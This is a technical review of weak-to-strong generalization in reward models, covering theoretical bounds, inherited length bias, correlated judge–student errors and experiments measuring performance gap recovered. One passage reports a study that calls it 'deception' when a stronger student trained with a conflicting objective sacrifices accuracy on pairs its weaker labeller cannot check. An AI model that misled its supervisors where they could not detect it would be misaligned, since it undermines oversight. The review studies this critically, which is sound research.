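Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive the size of the gain when the judge and student both give numerical scores. The student's pretrained features stay fixed, and training adjusts only a final layer. Let $j$, $s$ and $t$ be the functions that give the judge's score, the student's score and the true score of an item, and let

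$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]$$

be the average squared difference between two of them. The judge's error is $d(j,t)$, the student's error is $d(s,t)$, and the misfit is $d(s,j)$, the student's remaining distance from the labels after training.

With unlimited labels, training finds the function closest to $j$ among all the functions the student can represent. The theorem assumes that the truth $t$ is one of these functions and that they form a convex set, so that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. A linear final layer satisfies the convexity condition. Expanding the judge's error around the student gives

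$$d(j,t) = d(s,j) + d(s,t) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(j-s)(s-t)\right]$$

The last term can't be negative. To see why, move a small fraction λ of the way from $s$ toward $t$. By convexity, the student could have learned this new function too, so it can't be closer to the judge than $s$ is. Its squared distance from the judge is

$$d(s,j) + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(j-s)(s-t)\right] + \lambda^2 d(s,t)$$

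For a tiny λ, the λ² term is negligible, so a negative expectation would make this smaller than $d(s,j)$, which is a contradiction. Dropping the non-negative term from the expansion leaves

$$d(s,t) \le d(j,t) - d(s,j)$$

If the judge's error is 0.20 and the student's misfit to the judge's scores is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. Since the student can represent the truth, whatever it fails to fit in the judge's scores must be part of the judge's error. If the student can learn any linear function of its features, its error is exactly 0.15. It then copies all of the judge's error that its features can express and drops the rest.

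Rich features make it more likely that the student can represent the truth, but also that it can represent the judge's mistakes. If the student can represent the judge perfectly, the misfit is zero and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

In Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The trend was similar on a task much closer to reward modelling, in which small BERT models scored students' essays from 1 to 5 and a larger BERT learned from these scores. Charikar and colleagues also used the bound to predict which of eight labellers would produce the best student on each of three datasets of molecular properties. The prediction was correct for two datasets. But on one of those, the bound for the best student was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. The bound holds exactly only with unlimited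 labels and a student that can represent the truth, and here the deviations were large.

### When the student is too small

If the judge is perfect but the student can't represent the truth, a misfit of 0.05 between them gives the student an error of 0.05, which is worse than the judge's error of 0. For the judge with an error of 0.20, the same misfit is compatible with any student error between 0.05 and 0.45 if we don't assume that the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, with an extra term that grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve.

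They also swapped the roles in their synthetic experiments, so that an eight-layer network labelled data for a two-layer one. The plots mirrored the originals, with the misfit now matching the accuracy the student lost. The same reversal occurred without a swap when both networks had very little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned better features. In this theory, a student's strength therefore depends on the quality of its features, not its size.

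A small reward model distilled from a huge judge will often disagree with it. Without gold labels, a developer cannot tell how many of these disagreements are the judge's mistakes that the reward model avoided and how many are correct verdicts that it could not learn.

### From squared error to preference labels

Bradley–Terry training minimises a logarithmic loss, which the theorem for squared error doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for it. Let $s$ and $j$ now be the probabilities that the student and judge assign to response A being better. The misfit is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

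$$D(s\,\|\,j) = s\ln\frac{s}{j} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-j}$$

and the student's logarithmic loss on the true labels is at most the judge's loss minus this misfit.

Ordinary reward-model training doesn't meet the conditions, because it minimises $D(j\,\|\,s)$ and the method requires minimising $D(s\,\|\,j)$. If the judge only answers "A" or "B", its probability is 1 or 0, and $D(s\,\|\,j)$ is infinite for any student that is less than certain, so the method requires the judge's probabilities. The method also requires a convex set of functions, which a sigmoid on top of a linear layer doesn't provide. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore have the student learn a weighted average of $k$ such outputs, which adds an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

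They tested this with GPT-2 as the labeller and three larger GPT-2 models as students, on four text-classification tasks. Every student had a lower loss than its labeller, and the loss fell as the misfit rose. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, mainly because the students couldn't fully represent the truth. The inequality guarantees a lower loss but not higher accuracy. The experiments also left out HH-RLHF, the only preference dataset in the collection they drew on and the one that matters most for reward models. They excluded it because earlier results on it were extremely noisy, with no model apparently better than guessing.

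### Other limits on what the student copies

Several newer analyses study students that could represent the judge's mistakes but have too few labels or too little training to learn them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a linear student with exactly the teacher's features, trained until it fits every label. With $m$ labels, the student's solution lies in an $m$-dimensional part of the parameter space, so the student cannot copy the teacher exactly when $m$ is smaller than the number of parameters. With as many independent labels as parameters, the student recovers a linear teacher exactly, including its mistakes, so more labels from the same judge can make the student worse.

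More training can have the same effect. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. With abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but overtraining can make the student less accurate again. A developer who stops training when agreement with the judge peaks might miss the point at which the student is most accurate.

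The student's gains over its teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in simple two-layer networks the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. Under other training times and target functions, the improvement is smaller or vanishes.

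*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) traces a student's gains over its teacher to the teacher's bias and variance. Variance is the part of the teacher's error that would change if the teacher were trained on a different sample. When variance dominates, a suitable student can always improve on the teacher's scaling. A judge can give the same wrong verdict on every call because of the particular sample it was trained on, so consistency alone doesn't show that a student will inherit the error. By contrast, in the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), features that the teacher lacks entirely limit how well the student can perform.

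All of these models are far simpler than a language model. They show that the ceiling argument can fail for several reasons, but they can't predict by how many points a reward model would surpass its judge.

### Length preference as an inherited error

A preference for longer responses is probably the easiest systematic error to inherit. Nearly every pair has a longer response, and a language model can identify it far more easily than the correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets. In one of the studies it cites, a language model that followed a length-preferring principle reproduced 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, and the principle applied to more than 96% of the pairs.

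In terms of misfit, the worst case is a judge error that the student can represent exactly. For example, if the judge's score is the true quality plus a bonus for length, and length is one of the student's features, a linear final layer can reproduce the bonus exactly. The bonus then adds nothing to the misfit, and the student inherits it in full.

Training can amplify a judge's preference for longer answers, but it can also remove it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. Suppose these accuracies are 90% and 60%, and each case makes up half the pairs. The judge then has a length bias of 30 points and an overall accuracy of 75%. A student that can always recognise the correct answer learns that the judge usually prefers it in both cases, so the student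 reaches 100% accuracy and has no length bias.

Now suppose that the student's own sense of which answer is correct is right only 70% of the time, regardless of length. When it favours the longer response, the judge has picked the longer one in

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75\%$$

of such pairs. When it favours the shorter response, the judge has picked the shorter one in only

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 45\%$$

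The majority label favors the longer response whether or not it is correct, so the student learns to always choose the longer one. Its accuracy is then 50% and its length bias is 100 points. It would have done better by ignoring the judge's labels and using its own prior estimate of correctness.

In this example, a student that recognises the correct answer more than 80% of the time does not follow the judge's length preference. Above 75%, it can also beat the judge by relying on its own recognition. Real students have graded evidence about correctness, so their reliance on length would change gradually. If the judge were right on fewer than half the pairs with a shorter correct answer, a student that fits the majority labels would get those pairs wrong even with perfect recognition, and the ceiling argument would apply in full.

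Developers can reduce the problem by changing the data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) groups training pairs by whether the chosen response is longer or shorter and samples a balanced set from the two groups. In the example, the judge picks the longer response in 65% of pairs. After balancing, the student with 70% recognition learns to score by its own estimate of correctness and reaches 70% with no length bias, which is much better than 50% but still below the judge's 75%.

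*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adds a penalty to the training objective, meant to stop the reward model from relying on length. Stronger penalties led the model to rank shorter responses higher. Both remedies can introduce errors if longer responses really are better in some cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that reward models tend to rely on several correlated features like length, so correcting for one can make the model rely more on another. The decision that length shouldn't count is outside information supplied by the developer.

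### When judge and student make the same mistakes

A student can correct a judge's error from prior knowledge only if it doesn't share the error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how far two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Their full measure uses the models' probabilities, but for definite answers to two-way questions it reduces to

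$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. A κ of 0 means that the models err independently, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs and the student's base model on 700. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of pairs, and the base model is right on 140 of the judge's 200 mistakes. If their errors are correlated at κ = 0.4, they agree on 77.2% of pairs, and the base model is right on only 64 of the 200. Prior knowledge could then lift the student at most about 6 points above the judge's accuracy instead of 14, unless training brings out knowledge that the base model didn't use when prompted as a judge.

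To test whether similarity limits the student's gain, Goel and colleagues paired four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on gold labels) with three stronger students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. Students gained less when they were more similar to the weak model before training (correlation −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It falls to −0.35, still statistically significant, after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

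Goel and colleagues also trained each student on gold labels to see what it was capable of. On test items that the weak model got wrong and the gold-trained student got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. So it inherited more than a quarter of the errors that it had the ability to avoid. On items that the weak model got right and the gold-trained student got wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this entirely to knowledge transferred from the weak model, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same student can differ on close items.

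*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. This suggests that a judge and student from the same family are a poor combination if the aim is to surpass the judge. The results are correlational and come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. A student from the judge's family can still average out random errors, and a larger one may know things that the judge doesn't, but it is less likely than one from another family to have the right answer where the judge is systematically wrong.

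The judge may also favour responses from its own model family. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. If a training set mixes responses from several families, such a judge's labels will partly favour responses from models like itself, and a student can learn that preference from style alone.

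Choosing a student from another developer only partly avoids shared errors. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Judges on a panel also share errors, and a majority vote passes these on to the student. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Kohli found the equivalent of 2.2 among nine. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with specialised decision models and found that they tended to err on the same items. Its data couldn't separate the possible causes, which include shared training priors and disagreement among the human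 raters who supplied the gold labels.

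## Experiments with a judge weaker than the reward model

Theory can predict when a student might surpass its teacher, but not by how much. Most experiments on this question replace the judge with a small reward model, here called the labeller. Researchers train the labeller on gold labels, have it label new pairs, and train a larger student model on those labels. The labeller is quite unlike a prompted judge, but the design has the advantage that the gold labels reach the student only through the labeller.

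### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually report the result as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the labeller and a gold-trained student that the labeller's own student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{labeller's accuracy}}{\text{gold-trained student's accuracy} - \text{labeller's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the labeller scores 70%, and the larger model scores 80% when trained on gold labels and 71% when trained on the labeller's labels. The PGR is 1/10, or 10%. A student has a PGR of 0% if it only matches its labeller, and a negative PGR if it scores lower. PGR can also exceed 100%, because a student can outscore the gold-trained student, which is often called the ceiling.

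Random errors in the test labels don't bias the PGR, because they shrink both differences by the same factor. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the three accuracies become 60%, 65% and 60.5%, and the PGR is still 10%.

### The ChatGPT comparisons

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used small models in place of the people. One of their three tasks was reward modelling on the human comparisons OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT's reward models. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

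They trained each labeller on half of the comparisons and had it label the other half. The labels were soft, meaning that the labeller gave its probability $q$ that a response was the better one instead of just naming a winner. A larger pretrained model then made one pass through these labels. If it gives the same response a probability $p$, its loss is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A soft label of 0.55 therefore tells the student that the labeller found the pair close, which the bare verdict "A" would not.

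Students almost always beat their labellers, but they typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the labeller was only slightly smaller than the student. On 22 language-classification tasks, by contrast, students recovered more than 20% even with very weak labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

Remedies that worked on other tasks didn't carry over well to reward models either. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess puzzles but made no difference to reward models.

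Burns and colleagues leave open why the reward-modelling results were poor. Random noise in the human preferences used as test labels can't be the reason, since it cancels out of the PGR. A more promising explanation is that pretraining makes some properties of text, such as sentiment, much more prominent in a model's internal features than the quality of a chatbot's response. To test this, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of all the responses in the comparison data, without the preference labels. This generative finetuning raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the gold-trained student used for comparison had the same extra training.

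The extra training used no preference labels, but some of the responses in the training text came from people or stronger models. The student may therefore have learned what good responses look like from a source other than its labeller.

### How much the students copied

The students consistently agreed with their labellers at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the labeller's accuracy, so they copied many mistakes. For example, if a labeller is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and its student agrees with it on 85 and is one point more accurate, the student has copied 22 of the labeller's 30 mistakes, corrected the other 8, and made 7 new ones.

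In reward modelling, as in the other tasks, larger students agreed with their labellers less, even though they have the capacity to fit more of the labeller's mistakes. This is consistent with the idea that students have trouble copying mistakes that don't match their pretrained features, at least when data and training are limited.

The training curves are also consistent with this. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy on the human labels often rose at first, then started falling well before the end of the single pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points, or to a total of 30% to 40% when combined with generative finetuning. But finding that point requires the human labels, so Burns and colleagues treat this as an illustration, not a usable method.

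### A follow-up with small open models

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) repeated the reward-modelling experiment with open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B. They trained the labeller on 4,000 harmlessness comparisons, had it label another 4,000 and tested the models on a further 4,000. The students beat their labellers in most pairings. The plotted accuracies come from a single training run per experiment. With 4,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so small leads in individual pairings may be due to chance.

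The results were worse when they trained the larger model directly on preference pairs with SimPO, a method similar to direct preference optimisation. Students of the two smallest GPT-2 models didn't match their labellers, and stronger labellers didn't consistently lead to a gain. In this setup the student is trained only on which response the labeller picked, not on the probability the labeller gave it. SimPO also uses a different loss and scores responses differently, so it's unclear which of these changes made the results worse.

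Yang and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a second objective conflicts with the labeller's. In one version, they rewarded the student for harmful predictions. They looked at the pairs that the student ranked correctly without the conflict but incorrectly with it. In every labeller-student pairing, the gold-trained larger model was confident and the labeller wasn't on roughly a fifth or more of these pairs, and in some pairings on more than half. They call this deception because they theorize that the student sacrifices accuracy where its labeller can't detect it.

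For the reward models, there is a more mundane explanation. If the labeller's probability is 0.55, a student that moves from 0.55 to 0.45 increases its loss by only 0.02. If the labeller's probability is 0.95, moving from 0.95 to 0.45 increases the loss by 0.59. Any competing objective will therefore flip the uncertain pairs first, whether or not the student represents its labeller's knowledge. This can't fully explain the pattern, because Yang and colleagues found a similar one with SimPO, which doesn't give the student the labeller's probabilities. Whatever the cause, a second training objective could easily erase a student's lead over its labeller, because that lead comes from pairs the labeller got wrong, and the labeller's probabilities were probably close to 0.5 on many of them.

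Later work by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supports the role of prior knowledge. They evaluated hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students that started from early checkpoints failed to surpass their labellers, and students succeeded only after further pretraining. Yao and colleagues describe this shift as a phase transition.

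### Newer models on six datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives exact accuracies for more recent models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct labelled data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one set of experiments, and Qwen3-1.7B labelled data for Qwen3-8B in the other. The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each labeller learned from gold labels on half of one dataset's training pairs, then gave soft labels to the other half. The larger model trained on those soft-labelled pairs for three passes.

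They tested each student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the two other datasets in the same category, which neither model had seen in training. In this table, "lead" is the student's accuracy minus the labeller's, in percentage points, and all figures are averages over three training runs:

| Student | Training dataset | Labeller | Student's accuracy | Gold-trained student | Lead | Leads on the two unseen datasets |
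|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | +1.71 | +1.46, +4.80 |
| Llama 8B | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | +3.13 | +4.59, +4.98 |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | +1.74 | +5.79, +0.60 |
| Llama 8B | Anthropic Harmless | 70.02 | 73.11 | 72.54 | +3.09 | +1.97, 0.00 |
| Llama 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92 | 90.83 | 89.28 | +4.91 | +2.65, +2.26 |
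| Llama 8B | RAIL | 89.21 | 90.24 | 91.06 | +1.03 | +2.44, +2.04 |
| Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −3.06 | −0.04, +0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | +0.45 | +5.57, +5.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −0.41 | +3.61, +1.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | Anthropic Harmless | 71.80 | 73.28 | 72.72 | +1.48 | +2.05, +0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | +0.82 | +1.35, +1.85 |
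| Qwen3 8B | RAIL | 89.31 | 88.80 | 91.98 | −0.51 | +1.53, +1.72 |

Each of the six Llama students beat its labeller on the dataset it was trained on, by 2.6 points on average. Only three of the six Qwen students did, and on average the six scored 0.2 points below their labellers. The two worst Qwen results and the two smallest Llama leads are on HelpSteer3 and RAIL, the datasets with the fewest labelled pairs (about 8,900 and 3,900, compared with 13,000 to 58,000 for the others). This is consistent with students needing many labels to average out their labeller's errors, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

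On unseen datasets, the students beat their labellers in 22 of 24 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.04 points. Their average lead was 2.4 points, twice the 1.2 points on familiar datasets. These results may seem at odds with the paper's title because Le and colleagues are mostly concerned with how far the students' own accuracy falls. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 75.74% on that dataset to 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than guessing, but it still leads its labeller, which drops to 52.96%.

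Most of this drop comes from the change of dataset. On unseen datasets, the students score on average 6.37 points below a model trained on gold labels from the test dataset. Training the students on gold labels from their own training dataset would still leave them 5.22 points behind, so using the labeller's labels accounts for only 1.15 points.

The individual leads are less certain than their two-decimal reporting implies. The HelpSteer3 test has only 915 pairs, so a difference there has a standard error of about 1.4 points by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The reported standard deviations across training runs are hard to rely on, because about two in five are exactly 0.72 or 0.77 and none is above 0.77, which is odd for real measurements. The wins on unseen datasets are more convincing as a group, though they are not independent because the same students and tests recur.

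UltraFeedback's "gold" labels also come from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. A student that beats its labeller on this test is better than the labeller at predicting GPT-4's ratings. Without the four unseen comparisons that use UltraFeedback as the test, the average lead falls from 2.4 to 2.2 points.

### Where PGR breaks down

Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5%. It belongs to a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence term, which scored 89.20%. The labeller scored 87.97% and the gold-trained student 88.05%, so

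$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375$$

The test has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08 points in the denominator are one pair, and the student's lead is 15 pairs. If the gold-trained student had got one more pair wrong, the denominator would have been practically zero. With two more wrong, the PGR would have been about −1,500% for a student with the same accuracy.

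PGR is therefore only informative when the gold-trained student is clearly better than the labeller. This is a serious limitation for reward models, because preference datasets often leave a gap of only a few points between the two. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the gap is 5.31 points, and a PGR of 32% reasonably describes its 1.71-point lead. But in four of the six Qwen experiments, the gap is less than one point. These cases would dominate an average of PGRs across experiments, so the lead in percentage points is better for comparing them.

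Five of the twelve students in the table have a PGR above 100%, meaning they beat the model trained on gold labels. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. But human preference labels contain random errors, and a labeller trained on thousands of them averages out some of those errors, so its probabilities may be better training targets than single human choices. If so, the gold-trained student's performance isn't an upper limit for the other students.

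### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites pretrained features that would be useful on others. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and penalises the student for moving away from it. For each response, they compare the final-layer hidden states of the two models at every token and take the average squared difference $D$. The loss for a pair is then

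$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,(D_A + D_B)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss on the labeller's soft label, $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the differences for the two responses, and λ = 0.0001 sets the strength of the penalty. The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time and is no longer needed afterwards.

They compared anchoring with plain training, with the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, and with SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes rationales based on stated principles and the labeller makes the final choice. These averages follow from their published accuracies:

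| Training method | Average lead, same dataset | Students below labeller | Average lead, unseen datasets | Comparisons below labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1.20 | 3 of 12 | +2.43 | 1 of 24 |
| Confidence term | +0.65 | 5 of 12 | +2.53 | 5 of 24 |
| SEAM | −6.52 | 10 of 12 | +0.76 | 11 of 24 |
| Anchoring | +2.32 | 0 of 12 | +3.36 | 1 of 24 |

The confidence term helped a lot on language tasks but only a little with these reward models. Anchoring worked best on average. With it, every student but one beat its labeller on the dataset it was trained on, and the other tied.

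On unseen datasets, anchoring beat plain training in 17 of 24 comparisons and lost in the other 7. For the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, it cut the lead on HelpSteer3 from 4.59 to 2.08 points. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.61 points below its labeller on Anthropic Helpful. Even gold labels from HelpSteer3 left the larger model a point behind the labeller there, so the two datasets may reflect different preferences. For instance, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

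Le and colleagues chose λ using Llama on HelpSteer3, which is also the setting where anchoring helped most on unseen data. Excluding that setting lowers anchoring's average advantage over plain training on unseen datasets from 0.9 to 0.6 points. In the same setting, a simpler penalty on changes to the model's weights gave a larger lead than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.03 points against 7.93) but a much smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). Preserving pretrained features seems to help, but few comparisons support doing it through the hidden states.

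### Small labellers and prompted judges

In one respect, a student's lead over its labeller is more impressive when the labeller is a trained reward model than when it is a judge. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so a majority vote over repeated calls would be no more accurate than a single call. The student's lead therefore can't come from averaging out variation between calls.

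Le and colleagues' accuracy tables don't show how well the 8-billion-parameter students did when prompted as judges before training on the labels. The students, or at least the Llama model, as its name indicates, had already been trained extensively as assistants. They may therefore have outperformed a 1-billion-parameter labeller on some datasets before seeing any of its labels.

The labellers' mistakes probably also differ from a judge's. A small reward model errs largely because it can't evaluate difficult responses accurately, and those errors may be hard for a larger model to reproduce. In further experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students surpassed their labeller by more when its errors were harder to imitate. A prompted judge's preference for long or neatly formatted answers is easy to imitate, so a student may inherit more of that preference than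 of a small reward model's errors.

The biggest difference between these experiments and usual practice is which model is stronger. A developer with enough human labels to train a good small labeller would normally use them to train the large reward model directly. Developers who use a judge usually pick a large, capable one and distil it into a smaller reward model to save money. An 8-billion-parameter student can detect many mistakes made by a labeller an eighth of its size, but it is likely to detect far fewer of those made by a judge many times larger, and it may be unable to learn some of that judge's correct verdicts.

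## Experiments with a judge stronger than the reward model

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) distilled two judges into a much smaller reward model and reported scores for the judges and the student on the same benchmarks. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judges were GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. The prompt told both judges to score two responses from 1 to 10 without explaining their scores.

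Zhou and colleagues built training data in two ways from 10,000 items in Skywork-Preference-v0.2, a public preference dataset. In the unlabelled setting, they kept only the instructions, collected new responses from four small chat models, and had the judge pick the better of two. In the labelled setting, they kept the dataset's own response pairs but discarded those where the judge disagreed with the existing label.

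These are the results on RewardBench, a test of response pairs in four categories. "Plain" means ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the verdicts, and "full" means the method that Zhou and colleagues propose:

| Model | Chat | Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.1 | 70.7 | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.4 |
| Its student, plain, unlabelled | 93.3 | 37.7 | 69.3 | 81.0 | 70.3 |
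| Its student, full, unlabelled | 95.5 | 51.1 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 79.5 |
| Its student, full, labelled | 92.7 | 64.3 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 96.4 | 69.2 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| Its student, plain, unlabelled | 88.0 | 43.4 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 71.8 |
| Its student, full, unlabelled | 95.0 | 55.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| Its student, full, labelled | 91.3 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 91.3 | 84.5 |
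| Untrained student as judge | 88.3 | 43.2 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 57.3 |

Plain distillation made the student far better than its base model prompted as a judge, but still 12 points worse than either judge. The full method removed most of that gap. Only the students in the labelled setting scored higher on average than their judges.

### Edits, margins and regularisation

The largest change in the full method is to the training pairs. After picking a winner, the judge compares the losing response with its own answer, explains what is wrong with the loser, and repairs it with as few changes as possible. In the counting example, the repaired version of response B would keep the heading and the numbered steps, subtract the overlap, and arrive at 47. The student can't use layout to tell response B from its repaired version. Zhou and colleagues add the repaired pairs to the original ones, so the full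 method also trains on up to twice as many pairs.

The loss changes too. Bradley–Terry training treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike, and its loss keeps falling as the score difference grows. The full method instead asks the student to reproduce the difference between the judge's scores $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \left[(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - (s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\right]^2$$

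If the judge gives the broken response a 3 and the repaired one an 8, the target difference is 5. A student that predicts a difference of 0.5 has a loss of 20.25, and one that predicts 7 has a loss of 4 for overshooting.

Finally, the student keeps the output layer that predicts the next word, and training continues to exercise it on the judge's own answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \beta\,D(P_{\text{judge}}\,\|\,P_{\text{student}})$$

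Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual language-modelling loss and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities. GPT-4o's full probabilities aren't available, so β is 0 for its student. Like representation anchoring, this generative regularisation is meant to preserve the student's prior knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues added the parts one at a time. With GPT-4o as judge, the margins raised the RewardBench average by 2.4 points, the edits by 4.1 and the regularisation by 2.7. With Qwen3-14B, the gains were 3.9, 3.0 and 1.5.

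When Zhou and colleagues showed a judge an original response and its repaired version without the repair history, it often gave them the same or nearly the same score. Students trained on such scores from Qwen3-14B reached 75.8%, against 78.7% for students whose judge could see its own diagnosis and the old score. So the judge could repair mistakes that it had trouble noticing in a side-by-side comparison. Training on these pairs may therefore teach a student distinctions that the judge's scores don't reveal. That is a plausible way to surpass a judge without human labels, provided the repairs are improvements. On the RewardBench average, however, the full students in the unlabelled setting still trail the judge by 2.9 and 3.7 points.

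### Where the lead in the labelled setting comes from

The labelled students beat their judges by 1.2 and 0.6 points, but the judges' verdicts can't explain most of that gain. Zhou and colleagues had removed every pair on which the judge contradicted the dataset, so the remaining verdicts are the same as the dataset's labels, and the student never saw any judge mistakes that those labels could expose. The judge still contributed its edits, margins and text.

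Moving from the unlabelled to the labelled setting raised the full students' averages by 4.1 and 4.3 points, more than their shortfall in the unlabelled setting. The gains are concentrated in the Hard category, where scores rose by 13.2 and 14.7 points. Some of the improvement may come from the dataset's response pairs rather than its labels, because the two settings differ in both.

These leads are also too small to rely on. Zhou and colleagues chose the regularisation weights using benchmark scores, and the GPT-4o student's RewardBench average ranged from 76.0 to 79.5 as α varied from 0 to 0.3. On RM-Bench, the same labelled students score about 1.7 and 2.7 points below their judges.

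### The reasoning subset

Without the reasoning category, the labelled students would trail their judges on RewardBench too, by 2.3 and 2.4 points. The students in the unlabelled setting also do best on reasoning, where the plain student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts beats GPT-4o by 5.9 points and the full student beats it by 12.3. Neither used existing labels, and the base model scored only 42.7% as a judge, so it didn't start out ahead. This looks like a case of distilled reward models surpassing their judge, on items with verifiable answers.

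One possible objection is that stylistic differences in the test pairs reveal the correct answer. The code pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) match a working program with a buggy one and offer no obvious stylistic cue. Its maths pairs match a reference solution with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4. As *AceMath* (2024) points out, people wrote the correct solutions, which tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, and this may partly explain why some reward models score above 95%.

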